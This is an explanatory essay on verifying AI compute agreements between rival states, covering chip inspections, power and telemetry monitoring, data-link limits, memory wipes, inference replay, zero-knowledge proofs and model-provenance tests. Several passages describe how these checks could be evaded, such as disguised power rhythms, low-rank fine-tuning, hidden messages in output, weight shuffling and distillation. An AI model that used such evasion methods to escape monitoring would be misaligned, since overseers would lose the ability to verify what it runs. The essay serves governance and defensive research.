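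*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much data a group of chips exchanges when training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and when running it. In training, the gradients fill about 1.3 terabytes, and each group sends and receives that much at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the combined traffic averages about 260 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips running the model produces text at about 1.4 megabytes a second, nearly 200,000 times less.

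Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, along with extra numbers stored for each weight. For a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3, this training state takes up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes. During inference, by contrast, the weights stay fixed, and the machines can discard their intermediate results when a conversation ends.

### Shavit's 2023 proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip's built-in software would, at random moments, save a copy of the weights held in its memory and record a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. The owner would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips and check that the recorded training would have produced the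 saved weights.

Smaller training runs require more inspections because they use fewer chips or use them for less time. Shavit assumed that each chip saves a copy every ten days on average and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days. If an owner has 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need 771 chip inspections a year to catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is slightly larger than the example model's. They would need 24,300 to catch a run the size of GPT-3's, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Extending the formula to the light fine-tuning of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP gives about 850,000 inspections a year, or more than eight per chip.

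Detecting the largest training runs looked manageable. Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged that his framework does not cover small training runs, including fine-tuning of existing models. It also needs security features that are missing from many chips already sold. Many later designs therefore put the measuring equipment outside the chips, where inspectors can add it to existing data centres.

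### Power and activity readings

A training step alternates between heavy computing and a phase in which the machines exchange gradients and draw less power. In a large run, this makes power use rise and fall about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this cycle in the power readings of a whole site. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised large runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter has to take only two readings a second, and inspectors could clamp it around a supply cable.

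Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In a small experiment, the same disguise raised the compute needed to reach a given result by 93%.

These results need confirmation at a real data centre because the power readings came from a mathematical model, and the researchers had not checked its inference part against measurements. Some lawful work, such as bulk document processing, might produce a similar rhythm and set off false alarms.

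Readings from individual chips are more detailed. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. From five seconds of readings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. This method would require a device on every monitored chip and probably permanent monitoring on site.

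*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature and memory use. The method required no extra equipment and did not slow the chips. But the owner controls the software that passes on these readings, so inspectors would need chips that prevent tampering.

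Disguised low-rank fine-tuning was the hardest type of training to detect in both studies. Rahman and Tajdari's software detected it about 43% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp's detected it 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule for detecting when the weights change. The four disguises Gargiulo and Kulp used reduced training speed by 28–69%.

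An owner with enough control over the software can shape a chip's power use in detail. In one informal demonstration, an AI model scheduled the training of a small network so that the chip's power draw roughly traced the outline of a reclining man. The demonstration involved a single chip, but it is a reason to treat power readings only as supporting evidence.

### Limits on data links

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast groups of machines exchange data. Data centres usually have a back-end network for gradients and other large transfers, and a front-end network for users' requests and the model's answers. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for verified limits on AI development, would physically remove the back-end network.

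An informal assessment of Plan A's verification methods, from July 2026, pointed out that the front-end network is fast enough to carry gradients too. It considered a limit of 10 megabytes a second for each rack, a cabinet of closely connected chips. Inference needs only a few megabytes a second. At one byte per weight, sending an update for a trillion-parameter model would take:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours

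Ordinary training sends an update every ten seconds or so.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a stricter limit of 1 megabyte a second on two machines with two chips each. Training moved 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while running a language model moved about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images reached 700 kilobytes a second, still under the limit. A basic version of this check takes only a couple of weeks of engineering work and reveals the amount of traffic but not its content. But their version runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify the results. A version that rivals could rely on would need hardware outside the owner's control.

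Training methods that exchange updates less often are a bigger problem. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, though it still came in bursts that were easy to distinguish from inference. Newer methods also compress the updates heavily. Using figures from a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way, the July assessment estimated that a 10-megabyte limit might slow the training of a trillion-parameter model only about tenfold. The estimate is very uncertain, because the smaller model was trained on 20 groups of machines and a frontier run would need thousands.

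A tenfold slowdown is well short of the assessment's target of a thousandfold. That target is based on the AI Futures Project's hope of keeping undeclared chips to as little as 0.1% of the world's compute. Once training on declared chips is a thousand times slower, undeclared chips become the main concern.

One reply to the assessment argued for limiting incoming as well as outgoing data, because declared chips could otherwise keep receiving weights changed elsewhere. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes adding a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen group of machines, which would make it harder for groups to cooperate on training. Like a simple link limit, this design does not require anyone to read the traffic.

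### Memory wipes

A link limit slows the exchange of updates, but each rack can still keep the training state it has built up. Regular memory wipes would remove that state. The inspector sends the owner a random number, and the owner's machines use it to calculate enough values to fill their whole memory. The inspector then asks for the values at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. Machines that answer correctly must have stored the values, which leaves almost no room for anything else. Afterwards, the owner reloads the model from a fixed copy.

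Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports early tests of this method. Scaled up, the results imply that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them. The 24-hour estimate is scaled to 15 terabytes from a test of one slow drive, which took 95 minutes to fill a terabyte, so filling several drives at once might be much faster.

Estimates of how much memory would escape the wipe differ widely. The July assessment interpreted Amodo Design's figures to mean that over 100 terabytes would remain unwiped in a full rack, because disks contain spare storage that the computer cannot normally reach. Amodo Design expects less than about a gigabyte to remain if the machines run a minimal operating system. A contributor to Plan A replied that the disks could stay outside the racks. That would avoid the unwiped disk space and cut the wipe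 time to about 43 minutes, so a daily wipe would use about 3% of the chips' time.

Wipes and link limits work better together. If inspectors wiped a rack every 12 hours and limited its link to 10 megabytes a second, the rack could send out at most 432 gigabytes between wipes, less than half of a full update for the example model.

### Recording traffic and repeating samples

Inspectors could go further and ask the owner to account for everything that enters or leaves the machines. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes such a system for rival states. Devices called network taps copy all the traffic. The owner keeps the recordings, and the inspector receives only their hashes, which prevent the owner from rewriting the recordings later. The inspector then chooses recordings at random, and the owner has to produce them. A separate, isolated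 computer runs the declared model on the recorded requests to check whether it gives the recorded answers.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. It should also fit existing data centres, since new chips would take years.

Repeating a computation exactly is hard because chips round the results of their arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which may change the word a model produces. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that these differences give a cheating owner an excuse for answers that do not match, and can leave room for hidden messages in ordinary-looking output. Statistical checks can limit the size of such messages but cannot rule them out.

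The remedy is software that always does the arithmetic the same way. One reply to the July assessment noted that DeepSeek reports very little loss of speed from such software, and that the American company Thinking Machines reports a loss of about 5%. A critic of Cankaya's design was less optimistic, because every part of the software has to behave the same way each time, and any update could break this. Keeping the software in a whole data centre this consistent for years would be much harder than demonstrating it with one model.

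The July assessment also objected that rerunning a program shows that it ran, but not whether it was a training program. The contributor to Plan A answered that inspectors would accept only programs and weights from an approved list.

### Why a small sample can be enough

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s running the example model, each producing 1,000 tokens a second. The site records its output in segments of 10,000 tokens, or 864 million segments a day. Inspectors rerun one in 100,000 of them, or 8,640 a day. These contain as many tokens as one chip produces in a day, though the machine that reruns them needs at least 13 chips to hold the model.

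Now suppose the owner secretly does the light fine-tuning of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, this occupies all 100,000 chips for about 87 seconds. To account for the missing time, the owner has to invent the 870,000 recordings that the site would normally have made. If inspectors check each recording with probability f and n of them are false, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

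With f = 1/100,000 and n = 870,000, inspectors have about a 99.98% chance of checking at least one false recording. Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens takes a thirtieth as much compute and needs only 29,000 false recordings, so the chance falls to 25%. Inspectors could raise it to about 94% by checking one recording in 10,000, which would still take only about ten chips.

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. Cankaya assumes that a state in an agreement wants to keep any cheating secret. Such a state will hold back if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds what it expects to gain. To deter cheating, the loss must be more than four times the gain if the chance of detection is 25%, but only slightly more than the gain if detection is almost certain.

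This example depends on accounting strictly for the chips' time. The fine-tuning took 0.1% of the site's day, and an owner could easily blame a gap that small on a fault or a quiet period. But the owner would still have to get the new weights out of the site or use them there, and either could leave traces in the recordings. At two bytes per token, hiding the example model's full terabyte of weights in its answers would take 50 million false recordings, and inspectors would almost certainly check at least one of them.

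Innocent errors also limit how strict inspectors can be. If software faults caused one in 10,000 honestly made recordings not to match, this site would produce a false alarm nearly every day. Cankaya therefore recommends testing for common errors beforehand and agreeing on how to investigate a mismatch. Without such a procedure, a state could dismiss real evidence of cheating as a malfunction, or be falsely accused because of a software bug.

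### Bounds on the data and compute behind each output

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a test that does not require inspectors to read the owner's programs. The owner first commits to a fixed copy of the model and its software. The owner must then be able to reproduce any output from that copy with only a small amount of additional data and compute. Ordinary inference meets this condition because each answer depends only on the fixed model and the text of one conversation.

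The result of a frontier training run depends on all the training data and on every earlier step. By contrast, a conversation of 1 million tokens takes about 2 megabytes of data and, with the example model, about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training the example model from scratch took 90 million times as much compute and, at the same two bytes per token, 30 million times as much data. Splitting the training into small pieces would still require large amounts of data, because each piece needs the state left by the one before. That state is 10 to 20 terabytes, millions of times larger than the text of the conversation.

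The chip owner can own the computer that repeats the work, because the inspector needs only its hashes and limits on its data and compute. This makes the approach attractive to states with secrets to protect. Reuter and colleagues argue that a frontier training run could not pass the test, even using a training method designed to defeat it. The July assessment called the idea promising but had not yet established whether it works.

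### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner prove that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the weights. The main drawback is the computing time required. In the July assessment's experiments with very small models, proving that a model had produced a particular token took over a million times as long as the original computation.

Sampling might make even this affordable. If the owner had to prove one token in a billion, the proofs would use about 0.1% as much compute as the site's normal work:

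10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻³

The contributor to Plan A at first accepted this argument, then consulted specialists, who pointed out that a proof for one token has to cover all the text before it. With 10,000 tokens of earlier text, the compute needed rises from 0.1% of the site's total to about ten times that total. Inspectors could check a much smaller sample, but they would miss more cheating. The specialists said better methods were coming. The contributor also warned that mistakes in building these proof systems have sometimes let people prove false statements.

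*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The method depends on statistical properties that the paper finds in common kinds of neural network, and it covers only inference.

Other researchers want to prove facts about training itself. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that such proofs could replace developers' own reports. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that a fine-tuning run used permitted data and settings. Proofs like these would suit an agreement that allows some training with approval, as Scher and colleagues' draft does. An owner could show that a declared run followed the rules, but inspectors would still need another method to find undeclared runs.

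### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

The government inspecting the chips might also try to steal the model weights. If its equipment handles the owner's weights, code and customer data, inspections meant to make theft less worthwhile could give it a new way to steal them.

The risk is greatest when the inspector supplies the computer that repeats the owner's work. By one estimate, physical isolation could limit any hidden signal from such a computer to about one kilobit per second, for less than 1% of the data centre's cost. At that speed, the example model's terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak. Compressing the weights sixteenfold, which researchers have done with little loss of ability, would reduce this to about 16 years.

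A limit on the speed of outgoing data that protects weights almost completely would do little to protect training methods. A megabyte, which holds about 20,000 lines of code, would leak in a little over two hours, and an idea that fits in a few sentences would leak in seconds.

Cankaya's design tries to keep confidential data from leaving the site, even in encrypted form. Inspectors receive hashes and a result in an agreed format. The two sides can calculate hashes separately and compare them, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The owner also gets a copy of everything that the inspector's taps send out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the part of the system in which taps record and hash all of a site's traffic. Guards, cameras and random inspections would protect the equipment against interference by either side.

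Methods that collect less information pose a smaller risk, but inspectors also learn less from them. A link limit reveals only how much data moves. Detailed power readings are more sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. A site-wide meter that takes two readings a second would reveal far less.

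States may also refuse inspections they consider too risky, even if the methods work well. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investing in verification now can reduce both the costs and the security concerns that would hinder a later agreement.

### Which fine-tuning runs would escape notice?

Researchers designed most of these methods to catch frontier training. Fine-tuning a stolen model takes thousands of times less compute, so its traces are much easier to miss.

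Kimpson and colleagues' power meter counts small training jobs as normal. Their simulated site always runs four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, which together use a tenth of its AI equipment's peak power. At a site with 100,000 chips, each job would have the equivalent of about 1,250 chips. That many H100s could finish the light fine-tuning in two hours and a run of 10²³ FLOP, the draft agreement's post-training cap, in less than a day.

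Link limits have a similar gap because they do not restrict training inside a single rack. A rack of 72 H100s would need nearly four years to repeat the example model's original training but only about 16 days to reach the post-training cap. The rack's chips hold less than 6 terabytes, which may be too little memory to adjust all the weights. Low-rank fine-tuning would need less memory and send far less data between racks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that link limits may not be effective against this method.

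The table compares the methods for three sizes of fine-tuning on the example model, assuming a site with 100,000 H100s in racks of 72 and the speeds given above.

| Method | 1 billion tokens (3 × 10²⁰ FLOP) | 30 billion tokens (9 × 10²¹ FLOP) | 330 billion tokens (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inspections (Shavit) | About 25 million a year needed | About 850,000 a year needed | About 76,000 a year needed |
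| Power meter for the whole site (Kimpson and colleagues) | Looks like normal background | Looks like normal background | Looks like normal background |
| Link limit for each rack | Fits in one rack, in about 1 hour | Fits in one rack, in about 34 hours | Fits in one rack, in about 16 days |
| Link limit and a daily wipe | Can finish between wipes | Wipe interrupts it | Wipes interrupt it repeatedly |
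| Repeating one recording in 100,000 | 25% chance of detection | 99.98% chance | Almost certain detection |
| Compute compared with a conversation of 1 million tokens (Reuter and colleagues) | 3,000 times as much | 90,000 times as much | 1 million times as much |

The last two rows look the most promising for small runs, but both depend on difficult conditions. The detection rates hold only if inspectors can account for nearly all of the chips' time. Reuter and colleagues make their argument for frontier training, and it is an open question whether inspectors could set the bounds low enough to catch small fine-tuning jobs without blocking lawful work. Probes on individual chips could help because they detect training by its pattern rather than by its total compute, though a short run would give them fewer chances to detect it.

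Reinforcement learning makes verification harder because declared chips could generate and grade the model's attempts at a task without breaking an inference-only rule. When inspectors reran the recorded computations, the results would match. If the owner then used the data to train the model on undeclared chips, inspectors at the declared site would detect the updated weights only if they checked which weights the chips there were running.

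## Verifying which models run, and finding undeclared chips

A data centre could run a stolen model and still pass every check that its chips are used only for inference. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification between rival states, argues that checking only broad totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, is not enough to stop covert development or use. Inspectors also need to know which models the chips run and where those models came from, and they can only check chips they know about.

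### Approved-model lists

An approved-model list names the exact models that declared chips may run. To add a model, its developer would hash the weight file and the software that runs it, and file both hashes with the inspectors. The hashes commit the developer to those exact weights without revealing them. Rerunning a sample of recorded answers would show whether the site uses the registered model.

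The two runs have to make the same random choices. A model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it calculates. The computer generates this randomness from a starting number called a seed, so the same model with the same seed should pick the same tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method that compares answers this way. Within 300 tokens, it can tell almost perfectly whether the owner has substituted a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight. A completely different model would probably be even easier to spot.

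The list also needs a new entry for each lawful change to a model, because every fine-tuned version is a new file with a new hash. *ZKPROV* (2025) presents a zero-knowledge proof that links a modified model to its base model and to approved training data. An owner could use such a proof to register a modified model without showing inspectors the weights or the data.

These checks don't show where the base model came from. A state that stole the example model could register it under a new name as its own work, and every later check would confirm that the site was running the registered model. Inspectors therefore have to test a model's origin before they add it to the list.

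### Testing whether one model derives from another

The weights themselves are the best evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so a computing unit in one network does not correspond to the unit in the same position in an independently trained network. Fine-tuning adjusts each unit but leaves it in its place.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matches fall in the same order. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely, so the tester can calculate the exact probability of a match this good by chance.

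Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, and it found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% as many as in its original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

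A thief who obeyed a training cap could not change a stolen model nearly as much as Llemma's developers changed theirs. For the example model, 37.5% of the original training compute is 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 34 times the post-training cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The cap should therefore help keep stolen weights recognisable. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is a harder case because 85% of its compute was used after the original training.

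Disguising weights takes almost no compute. Shuffling the units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged but destroys the order that the simple test relies on. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which first matches units between models by their activity. It does not give an exact probability, but it separated related models from unrelated ones even after the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch. It also works across different architectures, and identified which layers Meta had reused from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in a smaller one.

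Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found another way to identify related models despite shuffling. They multiply together the grids of weights inside each block of the network, which cancels out any shuffling. They then remove a pattern that independently trained networks of this kind have in common, and compare what is left. In tests on language models with about 30 million parameters, the method separated every fine-tuned, compressed or pruned descendant from every unrelated model. It also correctly classified ten public models as related or unrelated to Llama 2.

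Their method requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, so a thief could evade it by expanding the network. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *Ghost in the Transformer* that their fingerprint survives expansion, fine-tuning and pruning. They calculate it from the weights a model uses to relate words to one another. These results come from models far smaller than the example model, and an intelligence service could put much more effort into disguising a stolen model than the researchers did.

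Even a clear match does not prove theft. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so an accused state could reply that its accuser was the thief. Dated hashes could help settle such a dispute if developers filed one for each important model as soon as they finished it. Two models may also be related because both developers started from the same public weights, or because someone merged several models into one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a test for such mixed ancestry that returns a set of likely sources at a chosen confidence level.

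Distillation is the biggest gap in the tests that compare weights. A student model that starts from fresh random weights inherits none of its teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues define such a model as independent, as do Thakur and Khoury. A thief could run the stolen model on undeclared chips, train a smaller student on its output, and register the student as original work.

Tests that compare models' outputs may catch some of these students. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a marker that an owner builds into a model as a pattern of meaning, which the model can express in many ways. The paper reports that inspectors can still detect the marker after fine-tuning and in students trained only on the model's outputs. However, the owner has to add the marker before the theft.

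*Stemma* (2026) presents a test that sorts a model's outputs into a limited set of decisions, because exact wording can change with the prompt or after adaptation. Output tests need less access to a model than weight tests do, but weight-based fingerprints are harder to forge, according to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field.

Another method uses a trace that training leaves by accident. A model remembers text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether the probabilities a suspect model gives to the owner's training texts follow the order in which the owner used them. If the owner shuffled the texts at random, an unrelated model would follow that order only by chance. The researchers tested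 more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong match arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less.

### Can rivals run these tests without revealing their weights?

Tests that compare two models' weights need both sets in the same place, and neither side will want to hand over its own. One option is to load both sets onto an isolated computer that can output only "related" or "unrelated". Each side would still worry that the other had tampered with the computer, as it would with the replay computers used to check inference.

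Inspectors can compare models by short fingerprints, without moving the weights. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fingerprint derived from the internal activity associated with refusing a request, and hashed so that similar models get similar codes. The owner publishes the code with a zero-knowledge proof that it came from the model's weights, and inspectors compare it with other models' codes.

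The proof shows that the owner calculated the fingerprint honestly, but not that the fingerprint is hard to disguise. *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025) notes that an earlier fingerprint, HuRef, also came with zero-knowledge proofs. Zhu and colleagues still found ways to alter a derived model so that HuRef's test missed its relationship to the original. A fingerprint based on refusals has another possible weakness, because removing a model's refusals is one of the first things a thief may do.

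Proving how a model was trained would answer the question of origin more directly, but Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider that this would take far too much computation for a large language model. An existing system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a much simpler image network. With their own method, the owner proves only how well the model predicts a piece of text, and must commit to the weights before the auditor chooses that text. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the auditor could check the result in under half a second.

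The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues needs this kind of score, so the two methods could in principle be combined. If inspectors wanted scores on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens, the proofs for the 13-billion-parameter model, at 131 seconds each, would take about 15 days on similar hardware. A frontier model would take longer. The suspect's weights would stay secret, but the victim would have to reveal some of its training texts and their order.

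All these tests also need something from the victim to compare against. If a developer keeps a model secret and files no fingerprint for it, a stolen copy will match nothing on the list. Unreleased models are among the most valuable to steal, so the list would work best if developers filed fingerprints for them too.

### Registers, inspections and intelligence

Inspectors cannot enforce an approved-model list on chips they do not know exist. Finding those chips starts with the supply chain. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, and suggests controlling the movement of AI hardware, changing its design, or both.

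Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the text of Plan A, explains that tracking new chips should be fairly easy because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. The United States and China could order these businesses to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check. A register would record who owns each chip and where it is, and owners would need permission to resell.

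Existing chips are harder to track, though their ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Plan A would trace most of the rest through chip companies' sales records. Each government would then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other could inspect.

Random inspections can show whether registered chips have gone missing. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 3,000 chips chosen at random, the probability that at least one is missing is:

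1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only for chips that have been registered, and smuggled chips may never have been. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI found evidence, in sources such as indictments and investigative reporting, that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is more than twice as high.

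Governments would have to look for undeclared chips with satellites, informants, intercepted communications and customs records. Large sites are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and more land than 450 football pitches. A site with 1,000 H100s would be harder to detect because it would use only about as much power as 900 American homes, which is less than many ordinary factories use.

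Public information alone would not reveal most sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 systems but estimates that they make up only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It counts only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time, and the leading systems now have more than 100,000 chips, so most sites with 1,000 chips would be too small to include. Intelligence services can see more than academic researchers, but they would be looking for people who are trying to hide.

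Text from a stolen model could also help identify it. Kuditipudi and colleagues can link a few hundred tokens of text to a model if the owner first repeats the last part of its training several times with the data in a different order. Each repeat of the last 1% of the example model's training would take 9 × 10²² FLOP, so the owner would need approval for each one under the draft agreement. The method has been shown only on small models, and it cannot help if the thief keeps all the text private.

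### How many chips would Plan A miss?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to limits and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% undetected. Other accounts put the undetected share as low as 0.1%.

Plan A estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China begins a competent effort to hide chips a year before the deal. Finding 98.5% of chips would leave 1.5% hidden, just above the top of that range.

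The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so even the lower figure of 0.1% is 200,000. The project's median estimate for a secret Chinese programme was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone later finds the chips. In the version of the scenario where China runs such a programme, the programme has about 500,000.

Plan A relies on the rest of the world having far more chips than China might hide. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce an AI that would give China a decisive advantage. That calculation is about developing a more advanced AI in secret, and stealing a model would let China skip most of that work.

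### What 1,000 undeclared chips can do

Suppose a state hides 1,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the same as an H100 at the precision commonly used for training. They would cost around $30 million to $40 million. In training, chips might average 40% of their top speed, so repeating the example model's original run would take:

(9 × 10²⁴) ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 260 days

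This assumes that fast links connect all the chips, nothing breaks down, and the state already has the data and a working training recipe. At the more optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues use, the run would take about 104 days. But a developer also needs compute for experiments. If the final run were only 9.6% of the total, as it was for OpenAI's spending in 2024, the whole project would take more than seven years at the slower speed.

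A state that has stolen the weights can start using the model as soon as it has loaded them and set up the software. Chips make less efficient use of their arithmetic when they generate text, so assume 10% of top speed. At 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the site would produce:

(1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1) ÷ 10¹¹ = 10⁶ tokens per second

That is enough for 50,000 streams of 20 tokens per second, each faster than most people read. If each token took as much compute as for the example model, the site could repeat the ten simulated attacks that AISI ran with Mythos Preview in about 17 minutes. It could also do the light fine-tuning, which takes 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, in just over six hours without an inspector present.

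The table applies the same assumptions to other numbers of undeclared chips.

| Undeclared chips | Time to repeat the example model's training | Streams of 20 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 7 years | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | About 260 days | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | About 26 days | 500,000 |
| 200,000 (0.1% of 200 million) | Just over a day | 10 million |
| 500,000 (Plan A's secret programme) | About 13 hours | 25 million |

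The training times in the lower rows are less realistic, because a state would probably spread that many chips over several sites, which would slow training. Spreading them out would not slow down running the model, since each site can run its own copies.

By this standard, Plan A's tracking would not prevent secret training of a model like the example. It is meant to keep hidden projects far behind a frontier that advances openly. If the largest lawful models eventually take 10³⁰ FLOP to train, half a million hidden chips would need about 160 years to train one. If such a model had the same ratio of training tokens to active parameters as the example model, it would have about 17 trillion active parameters, and the same hidden chips could run 75,000 streams of it at once.

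Chip tracking can therefore be good enough to prevent secret training and still leave plenty of chips to run stolen weights. Inspectors would have to track 99.999% of 200 million chips to keep undeclared chips to 2,000. Plan A deals with this mainly by making theft harder. Its licensed data centres would limit outgoing data so tightly that copying the weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. Those measures would not help if a model had been stolen before the data centres were ready.

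The hidden site's fifty thousand streams are plenty for an intelligence service or a research team, but far too few to run a large country's economy. The stolen model would also fall behind newer ones, and the state could replace it only through another theft or a large training run.

### Is such a system politically feasible?

Critics of Plan A doubt that governments could set up the system. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan assumes a US president could simply reorganise the industry. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts rule on property and constitutional claims.

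Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between the two countries, even though each could disable the other's computers. It also questions whether China would accept such an invasive agreement to close a lead of perhaps eight months. One of Plan A's authors replied that transparency would be an improvement even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose, and invited critics to propose something better. The author also accepted that a rival expecting to catch up would have less reason to sign.

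Checking which models run may be harder to negotiate than counting chips. Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. If an agreement exempted the computers of military and intelligence agencies, the approved-model list would not cover some of the most likely users of stolen weights.

The monitoring equipment isn't ready either, though according to Astral Codex Ten it could be available in one to two years. Registering chips could begin sooner, since it relies on ordinary paperwork and inspections.

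### Surveillance and concentrated power

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also warns that equipment able to read the traffic of almost every AI data centre would let governments watch nearly everything people do with AI. Plan A would let some services run without storing users' data, but the critic notes that this is guaranteed for at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and that governments could easily drop the promise later.

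Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the chip rules resemble American controls on addictive medicines. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, but people would not need a licence for their phones and laptops. The post adds that the Trump administration introduced similar rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chip buyers, as part of a policy for selling some chips to China. It also points out that OpenAI already monitors conversations and discusses whether to report some users to the police.

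This answers objections about registering chips well, but the objection about reading traffic less well. An approved-model list makes that problem worse because inspectors have to check answers against a registered model, whereas power meters and limits on data links reveal nothing about what users wrote. Designs like Cankaya's, which puts users' privacy first among its important properties, would give inspectors only hashes and results. One of Plan A's authors said the plan would still work reasonably well if a much larger share of services stored no data.

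The reply about home computers is also stronger for training than for running a model. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could link together in secret. But one powerful desktop computer could run the example model. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the model fills about 500 gigabytes, and the computer has to read about 25 gigabytes of it to produce each token. A desktop with enough memory that reads 500 gigabytes a second could therefore produce up to 20 tokens a second for one user, and a register of AI chips would not include it.

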